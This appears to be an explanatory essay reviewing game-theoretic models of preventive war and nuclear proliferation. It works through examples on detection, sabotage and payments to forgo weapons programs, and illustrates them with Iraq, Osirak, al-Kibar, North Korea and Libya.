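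In the model, T gains nothing by becoming easier to inspect, which suggests another reason for Saddam's secrecy. T's expected payoff is 0.38 whether detection is above or below the threshold, because D keeps the whole benefit of peace. But T has little at stake in the model. Saddam lost his government and eventually his life, so a ruler in his position had far more reason to open up than T does.

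By early 2003, Saddam Hussein may have been cooperating with United Nations weapons inspectors. William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, argued that the arrival of 100,000 American troops in Kuwait by mid-February convinced Saddam that the United States was not bluffing. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later recalled that Iraqi officials became almost frantic to hand over material and find people to interview. Spaniel reasoned that if imperfect information had been the problem, the United States would have used this opening to negotiate, but it ignored the change and invaded the next month.

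Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix wrote this in a memoir after the fact, and that his reports at the time stayed ambiguous until the war. That is a fair point, but their next claim is harder to accept. They said that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no program, the fear of missing a future one might have been enough to cause war. In their repeated game, if D is sure that T is not investing now, it does slightly better to wait, because it can put off the losses from war for a period without any risk. On the baseline numbers with N at 10, waiting is worth about 0.03 to D. The model leaves out the expense of keeping an army ready in Kuwait, which might have outweighed that gain. Their claim also makes the theory hard to refute, since no discovery about Iraq's programs could then count against it.

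Spaniel also argued, more constructively, that inspections make an investment more expensive as well as easier to detect. Inspectors close off the cheapest places to build, so a state that still wants a weapon has to use more expensive ones. The detection condition can account for this. In the two-period example with a p_s of 0.8, war was likely because the investment cost T only 0.05. If inspections raised that cost to 0.072, T would stop investing and there would be peace, even if detection did not improve. Inspectors who miss one program in five may therefore still prevent a war if they make building slow and expensive enough.

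Another dispute was over the cost of the war. Lake accepted that a rational preventive war has to be cheap and effective, but argued that the administration misjudged both. It judged effectiveness by whether Saddam fell, and did not consider the cost of governing Iraq or the chaos that might follow. He suspected this was partly deliberate, because honest estimates would have weakened public support for the war.

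Debs and Monteiro opposed a preventive attack on Iran's nuclear program because they thought it would be too costly. They noted that key sites were near cities or deep underground, that a limited strike would probably not end the program, and that American and Israeli nuclear forces would limit what Iran could gain from a bomb. A writer in the Washington Monthly asked how a strike on a few sites could be too costly if invading Iraq and occupying it for nearly a decade was not. The writer added that miscalculation was not a full answer, because the plan had included occupying and democratizing Iraq from the outset.

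Debs and Monteiro have a partial defense, because the strike condition depends on what leaders expect before a war, not on the war's actual toll. In 2003 American leaders expected an easy victory. But the model takes their expectations as given, so it cannot explain why they were so wrong. Debs and Monteiro similarly conceded that their framework cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be such a disaster. The Iraq case shows that the invasion could follow from certain beliefs about Δ, C and p_s, but it does much less to explain where those beliefs came from, which was the larger part of Lake's complaint.

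Uncertainty can also make war less likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a later model, states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities and keep revising their estimates. They fight less often than states do in models where shifts are perfectly foreseen. The two results are compatible because the states are unsure about different things. A state that does not know how large a coming shift will be has some reason to wait for better information. Waiting is more dangerous if the rival may have started a secret program, because the state may learn nothing more until the program has succeeded.

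In Debs and Monteiro's model, D also has only one chance to look for a given investment before it takes effect. But most weapons programs take years, so a rival that finds nothing conclusive one year can look again the next and compare its findings.

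## 2016: watching a rival's program and choosing when to strike

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modeled a deterrer that keeps watching its rival's program. In their 2012 model, a new weapon arrived by chance in a single step, whereas in the 2016 model T has to master two stages, such as enriching uranium and then building a working device, and D has to judge how far T has got. Coe's 2012 doctoral dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, included an early version of the 2016 paper, written with Bas.

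Every period follows the same order:

1. D attacks or offers T a share of the good. A war settles the dispute for good.
2. If there is peace, T decides whether to work on the weapon.
3. T's work succeeds or fails by chance. It masters stage one with probability ε and stage two with probability λ. With luck it can get through both in one period.
4. D learns which stage T has reached with probability σ. Otherwise it hears nothing. If T finishes the weapon, D always finds out, for example because T tests it.

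Unless the two states have made a deal, T always works on the weapon, because the program costs it nothing in this model, D does not reward restraint, and a finished weapon would win T a larger share. D therefore knows that T is trying but not how much progress it has made. In Debs and Monteiro's model, D does not know whether T has invested at all.

### Why D waits

This illustrative example reuses the values from the discussion of the 2012 model. D would win a war with probability 0.9 before T has the weapon and 0.5 afterward, war costs each side 0.1 in every period, and δ is 0.9.

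As in the 2012 model, D attacks only if T has more than an 11 percent chance of finishing in the next period. Waiting for one period earns D 0.2 more than war would, because T gains nothing by fighting before it has the weapon. But if T finishes, then in every later period D gets 0.2 less than war would have given it, a loss worth 1.8 today.

If ε and λ are both 0.2, a program at stage one has a 4 percent chance of finishing in the next period, so D does not attack it. A program at stage two has a 20 percent chance, so D attacks as soon as it learns that T has reached that stage. If stage two were much harder, with λ below 11 percent, D would not attack even then. Bas and Coe prove that in this case D would never attack earlier either, and T would eventually get the weapon.

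### How suspicion grows

Most of the time D does not know which stage T has reached. Suppose 100 programs start at stage one and D hears nothing for a period. On average, 80 are still at stage one, 16 have reached stage two and 4 have finished. D would know about the 4 that finished, so if no weapon has appeared, the chance that a program has reached stage two is 16 in 96, or 17 percent.

After i silent periods, D's belief that T has reached stage two is

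b_i = εS_i / (1 + εS_i),

where S_i = r + r² + … + r^i and r = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε). When the stages are equally hard, as they are here, r is 1 and S_i is simply i.

| Silent periods since D knew that T was at stage one | D's belief that T has reached stage two | Chance that T finishes in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 1 | 17% | 7% |
| 2 | 29% | 9% |
| 3 | 38% | 10% |
| 4 | 44% | 11% |
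| 5 | 50% | 12% |
| 6 | 55% | 13% |

If D expected no more news, it would attack once its belief passed 44 percent. If it instead has a 20 percent chance of news in each period (σ = 0.2), it waits until its belief passes 52 percent, because a report that T is still at stage one would let it safely put off the war. D then attacks after six periods without news. With other values there is usually no simple formula for how long D waits, so Bas and Coe had to compute it numerically.

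Silence does not always lead D to attack. The longer a program runs, the more time it has had to reach stage two, but a program that got there long ago would probably have finished by now. If ε were 0.3 and λ were 0.5, D's belief that T was at stage two would never pass 43 percent, however long D waited. If D needed to be more certain than that, it would attack only if it caught T at stage two.

### Different histories from the same strategies

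In the example, T gets the weapon in 41 cases out of 100. In 33, D discovers that T has reached stage two and attacks. In the other 26, D attacks on suspicion, and in about 12 of those T is still at stage one. Bas and Coe call the wars at stage one mistaken, because D is wrong about T's progress, though T does have a program, unlike Iraq in 2003.

A crisis can also pass without a war. After five silent periods, one more would lead the two states to fight. If D then learns that T is still at stage one, its belief falls to zero and the wait begins again. Coe suggests that this fits Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors found that Iraq's programs were still rudimentary. His example of a surprise is the Soviet bomb of 1949. He tentatively offers the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 as an example of a war on suspicion, but it fits poorly because Israel attacked first.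 Egypt did have plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

These differences come from luck, since the costs of war and the size of the shift are the same in all 100 cases. The model is hard to refute with a single case because it allows almost any outcome. But it does predict when attacks should come, which is when D thinks a program is close to success.

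D's patience also depends on being able to tell a late stage of T's program from an early one, which may be impossible with AI because the technology has no clear finishing point. D must also notice when T succeeds, and it may not. In their online appendix, Bas and Coe acknowledge that nobody is certain when Israel and Pakistan got the bomb, and they read the evidence on North Korea as showing that by 2001 American analysts thought it had had one since the mid-1990s. If T can finish in secret, the lack of a visible weapon is less reassuring to D.

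### Policies that can backfire

Better intelligence makes D more likely to catch T at stage two and attack, but also more likely to learn that T is still at stage one, which gives T more time. The table shows what happens in the example as the chance of news rises.

| Chance of news per period, σ | Silent periods before D attacks | T gets the weapon | War | Mistaken war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 36% | 64% | 25% |
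| 0.2 | 6 | 41% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 38% | 62% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 24% | 76% | almost 0% |

When D starts with very little intelligence, a modest improvement helps T, because much of what D learns is about programs that are still at stage one. Further improvement helps D catch T, so T gets the weapon less often but there is more war. Each improvement makes mistaken wars less common. It also raises D's expected payoff, even from the first row to the second, because D fights fewer wars that it could have put off. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, D gained nothing from better detection until detection crossed a threshold. Whether better intelligence has backfired in the second row therefore depends on whether D aims to stop the weapon regardless of the consequences or to maximize its expected payoff.

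Inspections are one way to raise σ. An analysis on the political science site Good Authority found that intelligence agencies tended to assess nuclear programs more accurately where international inspectors had stricter rules to enforce. The agencies tended to be less accurate about programs that relied heavily on imports, although trade might seem easier to track.

Sabotage can backfire because it makes D more patient. Suppose it cuts T's chance of mastering stage two from 20 to 15 percent a period, with σ at 0.2. D then waits through 11 silent periods instead of 6, and T gets the weapon 44 percent of the time instead of 41. But T gets it later, and mistaken wars almost disappear, so D may still think the sabotage worthwhile. A setback too small to change how long D waits would lower T's chances. By the same reasoning, a more skilled T may be less likely to get the weapon, because D attacks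 it sooner.

When D can strike more effectively, it loses less from war, so it attacks earlier. T then gets the weapon less often, but more of the wars are mistaken. In this model only a deal can persuade T to stop building, and reducing D's losses from war can make a deal either easier or harder to keep. Suppose that D knows T is at stage two. If war took 0.2 from D in every period instead of 0.1, D would never attack, so T would have no reason to accept a deal that D would offer. At 0.1 the threat is credible, and a deal can hold if D has at least a 25 percent chance of catching T when it cheats. If D lost nothing from war, that minimum would rise to 75 percent, because D would give up less to avoid a war and T would have less to lose by cheating.

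All of this assumes that D's only military option is a decisive war. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, added limited force that slows a program, which he calls hassling. T does not know exactly how good D is at hassling. If D becomes visibly better at it, T may expect an air raid instead of an invasion and so build more, which can leave D worse off than if it had never improved. Schram's example is the four-day bombing of Iraq in 1998, which may have convinced Saddam Hussein that he would face more bombing if he kept defying inspectors.

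### Who attacks, and when

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted a government as having seriously considered an attack if, for example, its leader authorized a strike that never took place or asked another country to help with one.

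Most of the attacks came during wars that had already begun. The Allies repeatedly raided a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi plants in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. (The attacks on Iran in June 2025, the subject of CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, came later.)

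In peacetime, governments have considered strikes much more often than they have carried them out. Fuhrmann writes that Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. President Kennedy considered attacking China's program before its first test in 1964. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but Washington did not respond positively.

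Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack a rival's nuclear program, or consider it, when the two countries have fought before, when an autocrat rules the rival and when their foreign policies diverge. In an earlier version of the paper (2009), they also reported that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. Individual cases suggest otherwise. By Fuhrmann's own account, the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. With so few attacks to study, a statistical test could easily miss such effects.

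These findings explain which states attack each other better than they explain when, because old enemies stay enemies for decades and regimes change slowly. To test their prediction about timing, Bas and Coe added intelligence estimates of each program's progress. They treated a program as close to success if the most likely date range in the estimate began no more than four years away.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes the results, which draw on 219 peacetime cases. The probability of an attack was about 6 percent when a program seemed close to success and 1.9 percent when it did not. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack if the program seemed close. The second result is more convincing because actual attacks are so rare. Bas and Coe had intelligence estimates only from the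 United States and used them for other possible attackers too, which weakens both results.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel began watching Iraq's nuclear program closely in the 1970s, and in 1977 it proposed to Iran that they attack it together. Iran declined. But in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes. The raid did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

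Syria was building the second reactor, at al-Kibar, with North Korean help. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected severe political consequences if the United States attacked a sovereign country without warning. Israel bombed the reactor that September, after disabling Syria's air defenses with a cyberattack, according to Schram. Few foreign leaders condemned the strike.

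Both strikes are awkward cases for Bas and Coe's model. In the dissertation version, they were examples of D catching a program at stage two. But for the later statistical test, Bas and Coe classified both programs as clearly at stage one, because neither country had finished the reactor it needed to make material for a bomb. On that reading, Israel attacked long before either program was close to success, when the model predicts that D would wait.

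A plausible explanation is that the best chance to strike can come early. The model holds the cost and effect of an attack constant, but a real program may become harder to destroy as it advances. A program with several sites gives an attacker more to find and hit than Iraq's or Syria's, which each depended on one main site. Bombing a running reactor can also spread radioactive material. If D expects to lose its chance, it may attack long before its rival is close to a weapon.

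Scholars still dispute how much the raid on Osirak achieved. It destroyed the center of Iraq's nuclear program, and France refused to help the program afterward. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that although the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons program. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had nuclear facilities that the United States did not know about or could not locate.

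Bas and Coe's data fit parts of both accounts. Bas and Coe treat Iraq as restarting from stage one after 1981, but also assume that it would have built a bomb if the Gulf War had not interrupted it. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the raid had a limited N. It gave Israel time but risked making the next program harder to find. A deterrer that expects this gains less from a strike than Bas and Coe's model assumes, and has more reason to seek a bargain that would end the program without a strike.

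## 1994 to 2019: paying a rival to give up a weapons program

D can also offer T concessions in return for not building. These might be money, fuel, an end to sanctions, or a larger share of whatever the two states are arguing about. T could take the concessions and build anyway, and D could withdraw them once it felt safe. In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel (2019) recalls watching President Obama urge Iran to accept concessions in 2009, setting out to write a paper on why this was bound to fail, and concluding from the mathematics that it could work. He then had to explain why any state builds nuclear weapons if a deal would leave both sides better off.

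### Why a payment can hold

Spaniel's basic game has no last period, and D sees any attempt to build. In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of the book, he finds three possible outcomes. If D would attack a program, T does not start one, and D pays nothing. The same happens if the weapon would cost T more than T would gain from it. Otherwise, D immediately offers a payment that reflects the value of the program, and T accepts. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period game, T builds in these cases and D tolerates it.

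The deal is possible because building a weapon uses up resources that the two states could share. Suppose the weapon would raise T's war payoff from 0.2 to 0.3 and cost 0.2 to build. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single cost of 0.2 is equivalent to losing 0.02 every period, so if T builds, the two states in effect divide 0.98 per period instead of 1. D can therefore give T most of what T would gain from the weapon and keep the rest, while T saves the cost of building.

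T has no reason to take the payment and build anyway, because the weapon would bring it only slightly more than it already gets, and that gain would not cover the cost of building. D has no reason to stop paying, because T can still build and would do so if the payments stopped.

Spaniel thinks such deals are common. In the opening chapter, *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, he writes that more than five times as many states could have built nuclear weapons as did, and that agreements explain the difference. His cases include South Korea, Japan, Australia, Egypt and three former Soviet republics. This is a large claim, since many capable states may not have wanted the bomb and so would have needed no deal to give it up. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a sympathetic account of an early version of the model, stops short of calling these deals the most important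 reason so few states have nuclear weapons.

### How large the payment can be

Secrecy makes a deal harder to keep. The online appendix by Debs and Monteiro includes deals in their repeated game, where D may miss an investment. In a deal, D gives T a share z of the good in each period in return for not building. Suppose again that the shift is small, with w_T(0) at 0.2 and w_T(1) at 0.3, and that D detects half of all investments. An attack delays T by one period (N = 1), which is too short to justify a war. Without a deal, T therefore builds and D lets it.

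If T cheats, D notices half the time and cuts T's share to 0.2 for that period. Either way, T has the weapon in the next period and gets 0.3 from then on. T keeps its word only if

z ≥ w_T(0) + [δΔ − (1 − δ)k] / [p_s + (1 − p_s)δ].

D is tempted to cheat too. If it stops paying, T starts to build in the next period and has the weapon in the one after that. D thus gets two periods in which T settles for 0.2 before T's share rises to 0.3. D keeps paying only if

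z ≤ w_T(0) + δ²Δ.

With these values, D will never pay more than 0.281. The least that T will accept depends on what the weapon costs to build.

| Investment cost, k | Least T will accept | Most D will pay | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.289 | 0.281 | No |
| 0.12 | 0.282 | 0.281 | No |
| 0.14 | 0.280 | 0.281 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.274 | 0.281 | Yes |

A cheap program is hard to buy off, because a deal requires the investment to cost at least about 0.13. T saves little by not building, so it wants almost the full value of the weapon, which is more than D can be trusted to pay. If the investment costs 0.05, both states would still prefer a steady payment of 0.287 to T building the weapon. But under that deal, D would gain by stopping its payments, and T would gain by building in secret.

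Spaniel argued in a 2016 talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, that a more expensive program can make T better off. When the cost is 0.12, T builds, and its total payoff is 2.78. When the cost is 0.14, T takes the deal and gets at least 2.80, while D's total rises from 7.10 to at least 7.19. Inspectors who close off the cheapest ways to build can therefore help the state they inspect by making a deal possible.

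A more patient T demands more, because it pays for the weapon once and benefits from it forever. As the discount factor approaches 1, the lowest cost at which a deal can hold therefore rises from 0.13 to 0.15. In many other repeated games, patience makes cooperation easier, because states that care more about the future have more to lose from a breakdown.

Payments can still substantially reduce the share of investments D has to catch to keep the peace when the shift is large enough for D to fight over it. With the baseline shift of 0.4 and an investment cost of 0.05, peace without payments required D to catch 98.6 percent of investments. With payments, D has to catch 73 percent if an attack delays T by one period and 91 percent if it delays T by ten. The figure rises because a more effective attack makes war a better alternative to paying, which lowers the most that D will pay.

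### Why the offer may come late

In Spaniel's model, D makes its offer immediately, but Bas and Coe conclude in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) that the timing depends on how far the program has advanced. They predict that deals are most likely when the program is still rudimentary or when D believes the program is close to success, and least likely in between.

D responds with sanctions if T breaks an early deal, but attacks at once if T breaks a late one. T still gets more from a late deal because it is giving up a program that would probably soon have succeeded. If T expects a generous late offer, it will refuse an early one and keep working on the program.

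D would therefore gain if it could credibly promise never to pay T to give up an advanced program, because T might then settle early for less. But T knows that once the program is advanced, D would rather pay than fight. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear deals supports their predictions.

Bas and Coe also conclude that a deal is possible only if conflict would occur without one, whereas Spaniel's deals occur when D would not attack. The results probably differ because of the cost of building. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, the program costs T nothing, so conflict is the only waste that a deal can prevent. If a program is expensive, avoiding that expense can be enough reason to make a deal.

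T also has to convince D that payment will end the program. Carnegie Endowment (2018) notes that a state's threat to build nuclear weapons wins concessions only if the state also assures its rival that it will give them up in return. Technical problems or outside pressure can push even a determined state toward such a bargain, and Libya faced both in 2003.

### A threat that is weak now and stronger later

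These deals depend on D's willingness to fight staying much the same. Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, considers a D that is too weary of war to attack now but will recover. Once it recovers, its threat alone will stop T from building, so it will have no reason to pay. T can foresee this, so it builds while it still can.

Suppose building would raise T's war payoff from 0.2 to 0.6 and cost 0.05, and that D sees everything but cannot fight until the next period. If T waits, it will get 0.2 in every later period, which is worth 1.8 today, so its total would be only 2.8 even if D handed over the whole good now. If T builds now, it will get 0.6 in every later period, which is worth 5.4 today, so its total will be at least 5.35 after the cost of building. Both states would do slightly better if T didn't build and D paid it about 0.557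 in every period, but D would stop paying that much as soon as it was ready to fight.

Spaniel applies this to the Soviet bomb. After the Second World War the United States was unwilling to attack its former ally, so the Soviet Union could build a bomb without much fear of a strike. But Soviet leaders had reason to expect American threats to become more credible, and Spaniel argues that this is why they built the bomb, which they tested in 1949.

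This differs from Bas and Coe's explanation of American restraint, in which Washington waited because it thought the Soviet test was still years away. Both could be right, since a tired government has more reason to believe it can wait. Some evidence suggests that American reluctance faded. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was willing to risk a strike on Cuba that would have killed Soviet troops. But he had aerial photographs of the targets, which Truman lacked in the late 1940s, so the earlier restraint may have owed as much to poor intelligence as to exhaustion.

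It is also unclear what the United States could have offered. The argument holds only if there was a payment that Stalin would have accepted had he trusted Washington to continue it. The Soviet Union put roughly one in every 400 of its people to work on the bomb, so it would have saved a great deal by not building one. That makes a bargain conceivable, but it is weak evidence that Stalin wanted one.

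The same problem arises if T expects to lose its ability to build. In his 2016 talk, Spaniel argued that D would stop paying once T could no longer build. If T expects sabotage or tighter export controls, it has a reason to build now. Spaniel also gave uncertainty as a separate cause of failure. In the small-shift example, a payment of 0.275 satisfies T if its program costs 0.2, but not if it costs 0.14. If D cannot tell which cost is correct, it may offer 0.275 and accept some risk that T builds.

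### North Korea, 1994 to 2002

In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, asked for special access to suspected facilities in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to Ploughshares, which opposes nuclear weapons, the United States was prepared to bomb the facilities, but the Clinton administration turned toward diplomacy because of the risk of a second Korean War.

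The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its nuclear program. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), it would receive in return two nuclear power reactors of a type less useful for making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready, it would also receive heavy fuel oil, 50,000 tons in 1995 and 500,000 tons in each later year. *Marching Toward a U.S.-North Korea Summit* (2018) adds that the agreement included security guarantees and steps toward normal relations.

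The oil worked much like z in the model, since the United States could stop the shipments if North Korea cheated. The reactors were a single large payment that would come years later. North Korea also had at least five years before it had to make its largest concessions, which were dismantling its existing facilities and settling the IAEA's demand to inspect suspected nuclear waste sites. Each side thus held something back in case the other broke its word.

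The president could not guarantee on his own that the United States would keep its word. The day before the signing, Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange the financing and construction of the reactors. But he could not spend money without Congress, whose role the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* described as critical. The annual cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million, and the administration had to find the money every year. The model omits this division between president and Congress, because a single actor, D, both makes the promise and pays for it.

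Detection was also uneven. The Framework froze known facilities but postponed the inspections that might have accounted for North Korea's earlier nuclear work, and suspicions of secret activity continued. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that in October 2002 North Korea admitted, under American diplomatic pressure, that it was running a secret nuclear weapons program. The Framework collapsed over the following months, before either reactor was finished.

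In Debs and Monteiro's terms, North Korea cheated because the payments it expected were too small to compensate it for giving up a weapon it had a fair chance of building undetected. Doubts about future American payments would have had the same effect as a smaller z. It is hard to say how much the small payments and the doubts each contributed, because a state that plans to cheat anyway also has reason to complain about late deliveries.

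The case partly fits Bas and Coe's theory. It looks like a late deal, because by 2002 American intelligence thought that North Korea had probably made at least one nuclear weapon, and the United States had considered an attack before it offered the deal. But the discovery of the secret program did not lead to immediate conflict. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and later that year it joined talks with North Korea and four other countries. If North Korean leaders had expected such a mild response, the agreement lacked the punishment that is supposed to sustain a late deal.

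A deal that eventually fails can still leave D better off than no deal would. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argues that the Framework restrained North Korea's nuclear ambitions for almost a decade and that the country would otherwise have a larger arsenal. That is plausible, because a frozen reactor produces no new plutonium, though nobody can know what North Korea or the United States would have done without the agreement. CNAS (2019), a Washington research group, concluded from nonproliferation deals more generally that the executive branch should consult Congress more closely, so that states that forgo nuclear weapons get the benefits they were promised.

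### Libya, 2003 to 2011

Libya gave up its program altogether. Muammar Qaddafi began seeking a nuclear weapon in 1970, the year after he took power. In late 2001 or early 2002, his government paid between $100 million and $200 million for a complete uranium enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a history of the negotiations that ended the program, finds that Libyan leaders believed in 2003 that they were only a few years from a weapon. But Braut-Hegghammer describes the project as closer to a plan than a program, because Libya lacked the expertise to use much of what it bought.

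From 1986 to 1998 no deal could have worked, because the United States wanted to remove Qaddafi from power and could not compensate him for that. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their main demands. The United Nations would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while the United States would keep its own sanctions until Libya gave up its weapons programs. Libya handed over the suspects in 1999, and secret talks about the weapons began in March 2003.

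Libyan officials denied having a nuclear program until American and British intelligence showed them evidence of it. In October 2003 the United States and Britain stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. Libya let in a team of experts within two weeks. In November the Americans presented a recording of Khan discussing the program with the Libyan official who ran it. During a second visit in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a weapon and handed over designs for a warhead.

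Better detection also reduces the concession needed for a deal in Debs and Monteiro's game. With a power shift of 0.4, an investment cost of 0.05 and a 50 percent chance of detection, T needs an extra 0.18 in every period to refrain from investing. If the chance of detection rises to 90 percent, T needs only an extra 0.03. Libya could demand less for giving up its program once it knew how much its rivals could detect. Privacy also mattered, because Qaddafi feared that his enemies would use any admission as an excuse to attack. According to his son, their discretion reassured him.

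On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear program, destroy its chemical weapons and longer-range missiles, and accept inspections. By September 2004 all the equipment from Khan's network had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

*They Will Laugh at Us* offers good evidence that fear alone did not bring Qaddafi into the deal, although President Bush and Vice President Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with frightening him into it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Qaddafi took American threats more seriously but still expanded his program. He nearly backed out of the deal when American troops captured Saddam Hussein in mid-December 2003, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to reassure him by telephone. A stronger threat can thus make a deal harder to reach if T thinks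 D will attack whatever T does. Still, Libya approached British intelligence about its weapons in early 2003, as the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, so the threat probably contributed to the deal.

Britain put its side of the bargain in writing in June 2006, when it and Libya signed a letter promising not to use force against each other. Five years later Britain and the United States intervened in Libya's civil war and helped topple Qaddafi, whom rebels then killed. Accounts by people in the White House meetings suggest that the 2003 deal hardly came up. Most of the discussion was about preventing a massacre and supporting democracy in the region, though a few younger officials worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons.

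In Spaniel's argument, D keeps its word because T would otherwise build. Libya had given up the equipment it needed to build, which left Qaddafi exposed. But the Western governments kept to the deal for a time after Libya disarmed, and they turned on Qaddafi because they had come to care about something outside the original bargain, not because they wanted to avoid paying him. A model with a single disputed good leaves out this kind of change.

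North Korea had kept more protection against a broken promise. Under the Agreed Framework, its reactor was frozen but intact, so the government could threaten to restart it if the payments stopped. A freeze gives T this protection but leaves D exposed, because T can quickly resume the program if the deal fails.

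## Power that shifts in many small steps

A first nuclear weapon changes the balance of power in one jump, and the models of preventive strikes and nuclear deals depend on that jump. Most military power grows gradually, as a state adds ships, divisions or railway lines. Such growth seems safe by Powell's reasoning, because little power shifts in any one period.

Colin Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, found that a slow shift in power can also cause war if it persists, and that the war may come only after a delay. A long record of peaceful adjustment is therefore weak evidence that a transition is safe. But Krainin treats the shift as exogenous, so the declining state in the model cannot offer its rival concessions to stop it.

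### War over the cost of arming

Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, made each step of the shift in Powell's 1999 model a choice that T has to pay for. Every period follows the same order:

1. T decides whether to arm. Each step costs k and immediately lowers D's chance of victory by Δ.
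2. D sees what T has done, and either attacks or offers T a share of the good.
3. T accepts the offer or fights. A war settles the dispute for good.

T can take up to M steps, and it would be certain to win a war once it had taken all of them. As in Powell's model, war destroys C in every later period. Neither side arms after a war, because nothing is left to bargain over.

The baseline values are again w_T(0) = 0.2, w_D(0) = 0.6, C = 0.2 and δ = 0.9. If the two states bear the cost of war equally, D starts with a 70 percent chance of victory. Suppose T can reduce that chance to zero in 14 steps of 0.05, and each step costs T 0.3.

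D could appease T by giving it the least it will accept in each period while T keeps arming. T would settle for only 0.07 after its first step, because it expects to be stronger soon. Its share would then rise by 0.05 with each step until it reached 0.67, and jump to 0.9 with the last step, when T has no further gains in strength to wait for.

These concessions also have to cover the cost of T's arms, even though those arms weaken D. If T fought now, it would never have to arm again, so it accepts peace only if its share makes up for the cost of the next step. This adds δk, or 0.27, to what D must give T in every period until the last step.

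After T's first step, the cost of the 13 that remain is worth 2.01 today. War would destroy 0.2 in every period, which is worth 2. D therefore attacks, by a narrow margin. In general, if T has just armed and has m steps left, D attacks if

δ(1 − δ^m)k > C.

The size of each step does not appear in this condition. If T could make the same total gain faster, in 10 steps of 0.07, D would lose only 1.65 from the nine steps after the first and would make concessions instead of fighting, so in this example only the slower transition leads to war.

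However, the condition is hard to meet. The left side can never exceed δk, so a war of this kind can happen only if T spends more on arms in each period than war would destroy. That is hard to imagine between two states with large nuclear arsenals. The result also depends on war ending the need to arm, but many victors have kept arming against the next rival.

D sees every step in this model, but each step strengthens T before D can respond. If T arms once and D attacks, T gets 2.2 after paying for the step, compared with 2.0 if it does not arm, so the threat of war does not deter it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, perfect detection would keep the peace, because D could attack before the investment took effect. That result therefore depends largely on the delay between investing in power and having it.

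### Paying for a permanent halt

D can instead offer T a larger share and repeat the offer in every period, as long as T never arms again. Frendem and colleagues call this a grand bargain. The table compares it with the other two outcomes in the 14-step example.

| Outcome | T's share in peacetime | D's total | T's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeasement | 0.07 at first, rising to 0.9 | 5.49 | 2.20 |
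| War after T's first step | none | 5.50 | 2.20 |
| Grand bargain | 0.30 in every period | 7.00 | 3.00 |

The bargain avoids the costs of both war and arming, which leaves more to divide. Any constant share for T between 0.22 and 0.40 would work. D may therefore make a large concession when it would refuse to make a small one, because the small concessions of appeasement leave T free to keep arming.

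T could still take the money and arm anyway. By the time D noticed, the step would be complete, and a war could not undo it. D would still fight, because it would infer from the breach that T means to go on arming, and the remaining 13 steps would leave D worse off than a war would. If T had only one step to take, D would have no reason to fight after it, so D's threat to fight would not be credible.

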